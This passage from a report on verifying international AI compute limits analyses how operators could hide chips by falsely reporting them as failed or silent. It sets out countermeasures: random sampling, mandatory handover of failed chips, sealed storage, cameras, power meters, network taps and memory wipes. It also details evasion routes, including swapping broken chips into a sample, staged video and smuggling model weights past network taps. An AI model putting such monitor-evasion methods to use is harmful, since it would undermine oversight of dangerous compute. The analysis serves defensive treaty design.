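| 79 (1e24 FLOP in a full year) | 9,079 | About 340 |
| 16 (largest unmonitored cluster in the strictest proposal) | 9,016 | About 1,540 |

A count-based alarm would almost certainly miss the central estimate's 3,000 false reports, but they are the easiest to find this way. Eight checks are enough because a third of all the reports are false. The verifier doesn't need to know the true failure rate, so an error in the accepted rate no longer protects the evader.

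The checks would also need few inspectors. Shavit assumes that one inspector can examine at least 1,000 chips a year, especially if operators bring them to a central place. At that rate, nine inspectors could check every reported failure in the example fleet, and one could do the 340 checks in about four months.

Cankaya points out in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* that the number of checks needed to limit the *share* of false reports doesn't depend on how many reports there are. If 300 random checks find nothing wrong, the verifier can be 95% confident that no more than about 1% of reports are false. But training limits correspond to a number of chips, not a share. One per cent of reports is 90 chips in the example fleet and 900 in a fleet ten times as large. In the larger fleet, a 95% chance of finding at least one of 79 false reports would take about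 3,350 checks.

By the same calculation, if the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips failed at 9% a year, checking every failure would take about 1,800 inspectors, more than six times the 280 the IAEA had in 2021. Finding one of 790 false reports worldwide would take about 6,900 checks, or seven inspectors, and finding one of 79 would take 68 inspectors. Shavit estimates that 232 inspectors could catch a run of about 1e25 FLOP by sampling ten million working chips.

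### Hand over first, choose afterwards

All these probabilities assume that the evader can't correct a false report once it learns which chips the inspectors have chosen. Suppose the inspectors name 340 of the 9,079 chips and allow a week to produce them. About three of the 79 hidden chips will be among those named. The evader could break those three, hand them over with the right serial numbers, and keep the other 76. The inspectors would find nothing wrong, and the evader would have lost less than 4% of its hidden chips.

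To prevent this, the operator should have to hand over every failed chip, or place it under the verifier's seal, before the inspectors choose which ones to examine. The evader must then submit something for each false report without knowing which items the inspectors will examine. In Cankaya's design, the operator likewise commits to its records of computing work before the verifier picks a sample.

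The handover also needs a deadline. If operators had 30 days, an evader could report 3,000 working chips as dead and use each for a month before handing it over. That would yield about 3.1e24 FLOP a year, but the evader would permanently lose those chips, which could otherwise have done years of declared work.

### What the inspector has to establish

An inspector must first confirm that the chip in the box is the one on the list. Shavit notes that manufacturers often burn a serial number into the chip, which inspectors can read both electronically and by eye. On a dead chip, only the visible number may be readable. *ohgood a coordination body for compute governance*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that removing a chip's identifier should ideally make the chip inoperable. This would be particularly useful here because an evader couldn't move a hidden chip's identifier onto a scrap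 chip without disabling the hidden one.

If the operator keeps the chip, the inspector must also confirm that it no longer works. This is harder, because up to 15% of the unreliable servers at Meta passed a closer test. An honest operator will sometimes present a chip that seems fine, so a verifier that treated every such chip as evidence of cheating would soon falsely accuse someone.

The test matters less if the verifier takes the chip away, because a chip in a sealed box can't train anything even if it works. But if the test showed that a third of one operator's supposedly dead chips worked perfectly, while other operators' rarely did, the verifier would have good reason to ask why.

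Finally, the chip must not return to secret use. One inspection can't rule out a later repair, so the verifier has to control what happens to the chip afterwards.

### Return, storage or destruction

The operator could return its failed chips to the manufacturer, which has the equipment to identify and test them. Some already go back under warranty. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026), by the think tank IAPS, proposes a related method for enforcing US export controls. The Commerce Department would choose serial numbers at random from a central registry, and the owners would have to send those chips to an authorised facility at short notice. According to the paper, this would add only a small fraction to the number of chips that owners already replace.

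For failed chips, the manufacturer would report each return to the verifier and register any chip it repaired and sent back. This works only if the manufacturer is independent of the evader. A government could order a domestic chipmaker to confirm returns that never happened. An operator in China also has no official service for restricted Nvidia chips.

Sealed storage doesn't rely on the manufacturer. Each site would keep its failed chips in a locked room under the verifier's seals and cameras. Scher and Thiergart point out that it is easy to show that stored chips aren't running, for example by stacking them on a table, because chips need servers, cooling and network equipment to work. Stored chips can also be re-examined later if a better test becomes available or a dispute arises.

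But the stock grows every year, and the government that might want to use it can still get to it. After five years, the example fleet would have 45,000 chips in storage. If the government then broke the seals and could repair 30% of the chips, it would gain 13,500, enough for 1.7e26 FLOP a year. The verifier would know this had happened but might not be able to stop it.

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* suggests storing chips until they are unusable or obsolete before sending them to a disposal facility. That makes sense if the concern is commercial competition, since businesses don't want to rely on old chips. It is less reassuring under a FLOP limit, because a working ten-year-old H100 still performs as many operations per second as it did when new.

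Destruction is the only one of these options that permanently rules out repair. The same paper proposes on-site inspectors, with surveillance equipment for when they are away. Inspectors would need to check each chip's identity before it is destroyed, because there may be nothing left to identify afterwards. But honest operators would have to replace chips they could have repaired for less than a tenth of the price.

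A sensible rule might combine these methods. The operator would place a failed chip in sealed storage and then, within, say, a year, return it to an independent manufacturer, have it repaired under supervision and re-registered, or have it destroyed in front of an inspector. The registry would keep counting the chip until one of these happened.

### Lost and unrecognisable chips

Once operators must hand over their dead chips, an evader can claim that a courier lost them, a worker threw them away, or a fire melted them. There seems to be no public figure for how often honest operators lose AI chips, so a verifier that allowed for such losses would again have to guess the normal rate.

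Even a very small allowance could be too large. If the verifier excused the loss of ten chips a year, or 0.01% of the example fleet, an evader that kept them all running would pass 1e24 FLOP in about four years and 1e25 FLOP in 12 to 13 years.

This also suggests how to define the "large" loss that would trigger an investigation under Shavit's footnote. Under a 1e25 limit, 263 chips that disappear together could complete a forbidden training run in three years. Under the strictest limit, 27 would be enough. The threshold should therefore be based on the agreement's training limit and apply to the total number of chips missing since the agreement began.

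*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* would hold the latest owner in the chain of custody responsible for any chip that goes missing. One way to apply this would be to make the operator surrender a working chip for every chip it can't present. An honest operator that lost ten chips would have to give up ten more, which would be a tolerable nuisance. An evader would lose two monitored chips for each one it hid. This wouldn't stop a determined government, but it would give every operator a reason to keep track of its dead chips.

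After a fire, inspectors could identify the remains of as many chips as possible and leave the rest on the list as missing. Some honest operators would suffer for an accident they couldn't have prevented, so the agreement would need an appeal procedure.

### Chips that are only silent

A chip that stops reporting for a day leaves no broken part to examine. If it comes back in working order, that only matches what the operator said would happen. The verifier has to find out what the chip did while it was silent, and inspectors who have to travel to the site would usually arrive too late.

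Inspectors based at the data centre could reach silent servers in time. With two one-day gaps per chip per year, about 68 servers in the example fleet are silent at once. If one silent server in ten were secretly working, an inspector who checked 30 of them, chosen at random over several days, would have about a 96% chance of finding at least one running. But a running server might only be undergoing stress tests, like the ones at ByteDance, so the inspector would need to know what it was computing, and operators would be reluctant to reveal that.

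**Cameras** are the most mature instrument available, since nuclear inspectors have long relied on unattended surveillance. Cankaya proposes continuously monitoring who enters a data centre, what equipment they touch, and the perimeter of the building. This would help most against false reports of permanent failure, because someone has to carry the chips out. If every outgoing chip had to go to a sealed store or the manufacturer, guards could match each one to a record. But cameras can't show what a server in its usual rack is computing.

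The verifier would also have to control the cameras. IAPS considers remote video inspections cheaper than in-person visits but easier to stage, possibly with AI-generated footage.

**Power meters** can show that a supposedly dead server is drawing a lot of electricity. The meter should be on the server or rack, because 68 secretly running servers add only about half a per cent to the whole fleet's power use, which ordinary changes in workload could easily hide. This test is good at clearing honest operators, because a server that draws almost no power isn't training anything. Full power draw is less conclusive, since the server may be training or undergoing a stress test.

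Power readings are harder to interpret when a server is supposed to be working. Baker and colleagues would use them for compute accounting, but list several unsolved problems, including how to predict a job's power use and how to build tamper-proof server enclosures. They expect that verifiers' off-chip devices, including network taps, can be circumvented until there is substantial progress on such problems.

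**Network taps** copy the data that passes through a cable. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting them on every link between a data centre and the outside world. Each tap computes a short code, called a hash, from each piece of traffic and sends only the hashes to the verifier, while the operator keeps the original data. The verifier can later pick some hashes and require the operator to submit the matching data to a secure computer, which checks it against the declared work.

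Whether a tap can detect silent chips at work depends on where it is. If 68 silent servers train a model together inside one building, their traffic never crosses the outer links, so a tap there could reveal the violation only when the evader tried to take the results out. Taps on the fast internal network would capture the training traffic, but that network carries far more data. Cankaya says it is an open question whether such links can feasibly be tapped passively, and the engineering company Amodo Design is now studying it.

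Even the outer tap isn't ready. As of April 2026, Cankaya and colleagues had a design and a software simulation that ran at about 39 megabits per second, while a typical data-centre link carries 100 gigabits per second. They note that other researchers have built devices that perform part of the task at full speed, and they expect a small team to need a few months for a demonstration.

Cankaya and colleagues also calculate how much data an evader could smuggle past the tap. In the worst case, small variations in an AI system's answers could carry about 40 megabits per second out of a cluster of 200,000 chips, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Faked failures could also carry information, because the operator can choose when an answer breaks off. They expect about 96 failures a day in such a cluster, based on the failure rate from Meta's Llama 3 run. Those failures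 could carry only about 1,000 bits a day, far too little to smuggle out a model, but they still suggest screening the records for suspicious failure rates.

A less familiar method is to wipe a server's memory before it returns to service. The verifier fills the memory with random data and then asks for pieces of it, which the server can supply promptly only if nothing else occupies the space. An evader would have to move any unfinished training off the server before the wipe. Cankaya estimates that the wipe would take tens of minutes for working memory and hours for built-in drives. At Delta's rate of 30 outages per server a year, a 30-minute wipe would take up 15 hours a year, or less than 0.2% of the server's time. The method has been tested only in early experiments, and it wouldn't help if the evader had already copied its results to another machine.

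### Secrecy and cost

Operators have less reason to object to checks on failed chips than to monitoring of working ones. A failed chip has to leave its server anyway, and the inspector doesn't need to enter the data centre. Shavit suggests removing sensitive parts such as storage drives, then taking the chips to a neutral site. An operator might still worry about what a rival government could learn from a chip with a secret design, and would probably rather have it destroyed than hand it over.

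Cameras, meters and taps would operate inside working data centres that hold trade secrets and possibly military systems. Cankaya assumes that a hostile verifier might corrupt its own inspectors or monitoring equipment to steal information, so he would let the operator watch everything the taps send out. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* is more optimistic, because the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to disclose where their nuclear weapons bases were and let each other's inspectors in. But it also predicts that states will accept less intrusion for AI, at least while they consider AI security a lower priority.

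Cankaya expects monitoring equipment to be politically acceptable only if it costs less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. The example fleet would cost about $3.1 billion at the price used earlier, so those limits are $310 million and $31 million. Nine inspectors and a sealed storeroom should cost far less than $31 million. The cost of a full set of taps and meters is uncertain because nobody has built a complete system yet.

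Shavit warns that the strictest verification measures may make states less likely to comply. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* adds that the strongest nuclear inspection systems all grew out of weaker ones. An AI agreement could likewise begin by taking custody of failed chips and checking a sample of them. It could add instruments for checking the silent ones after those instruments had passed realistic tests.
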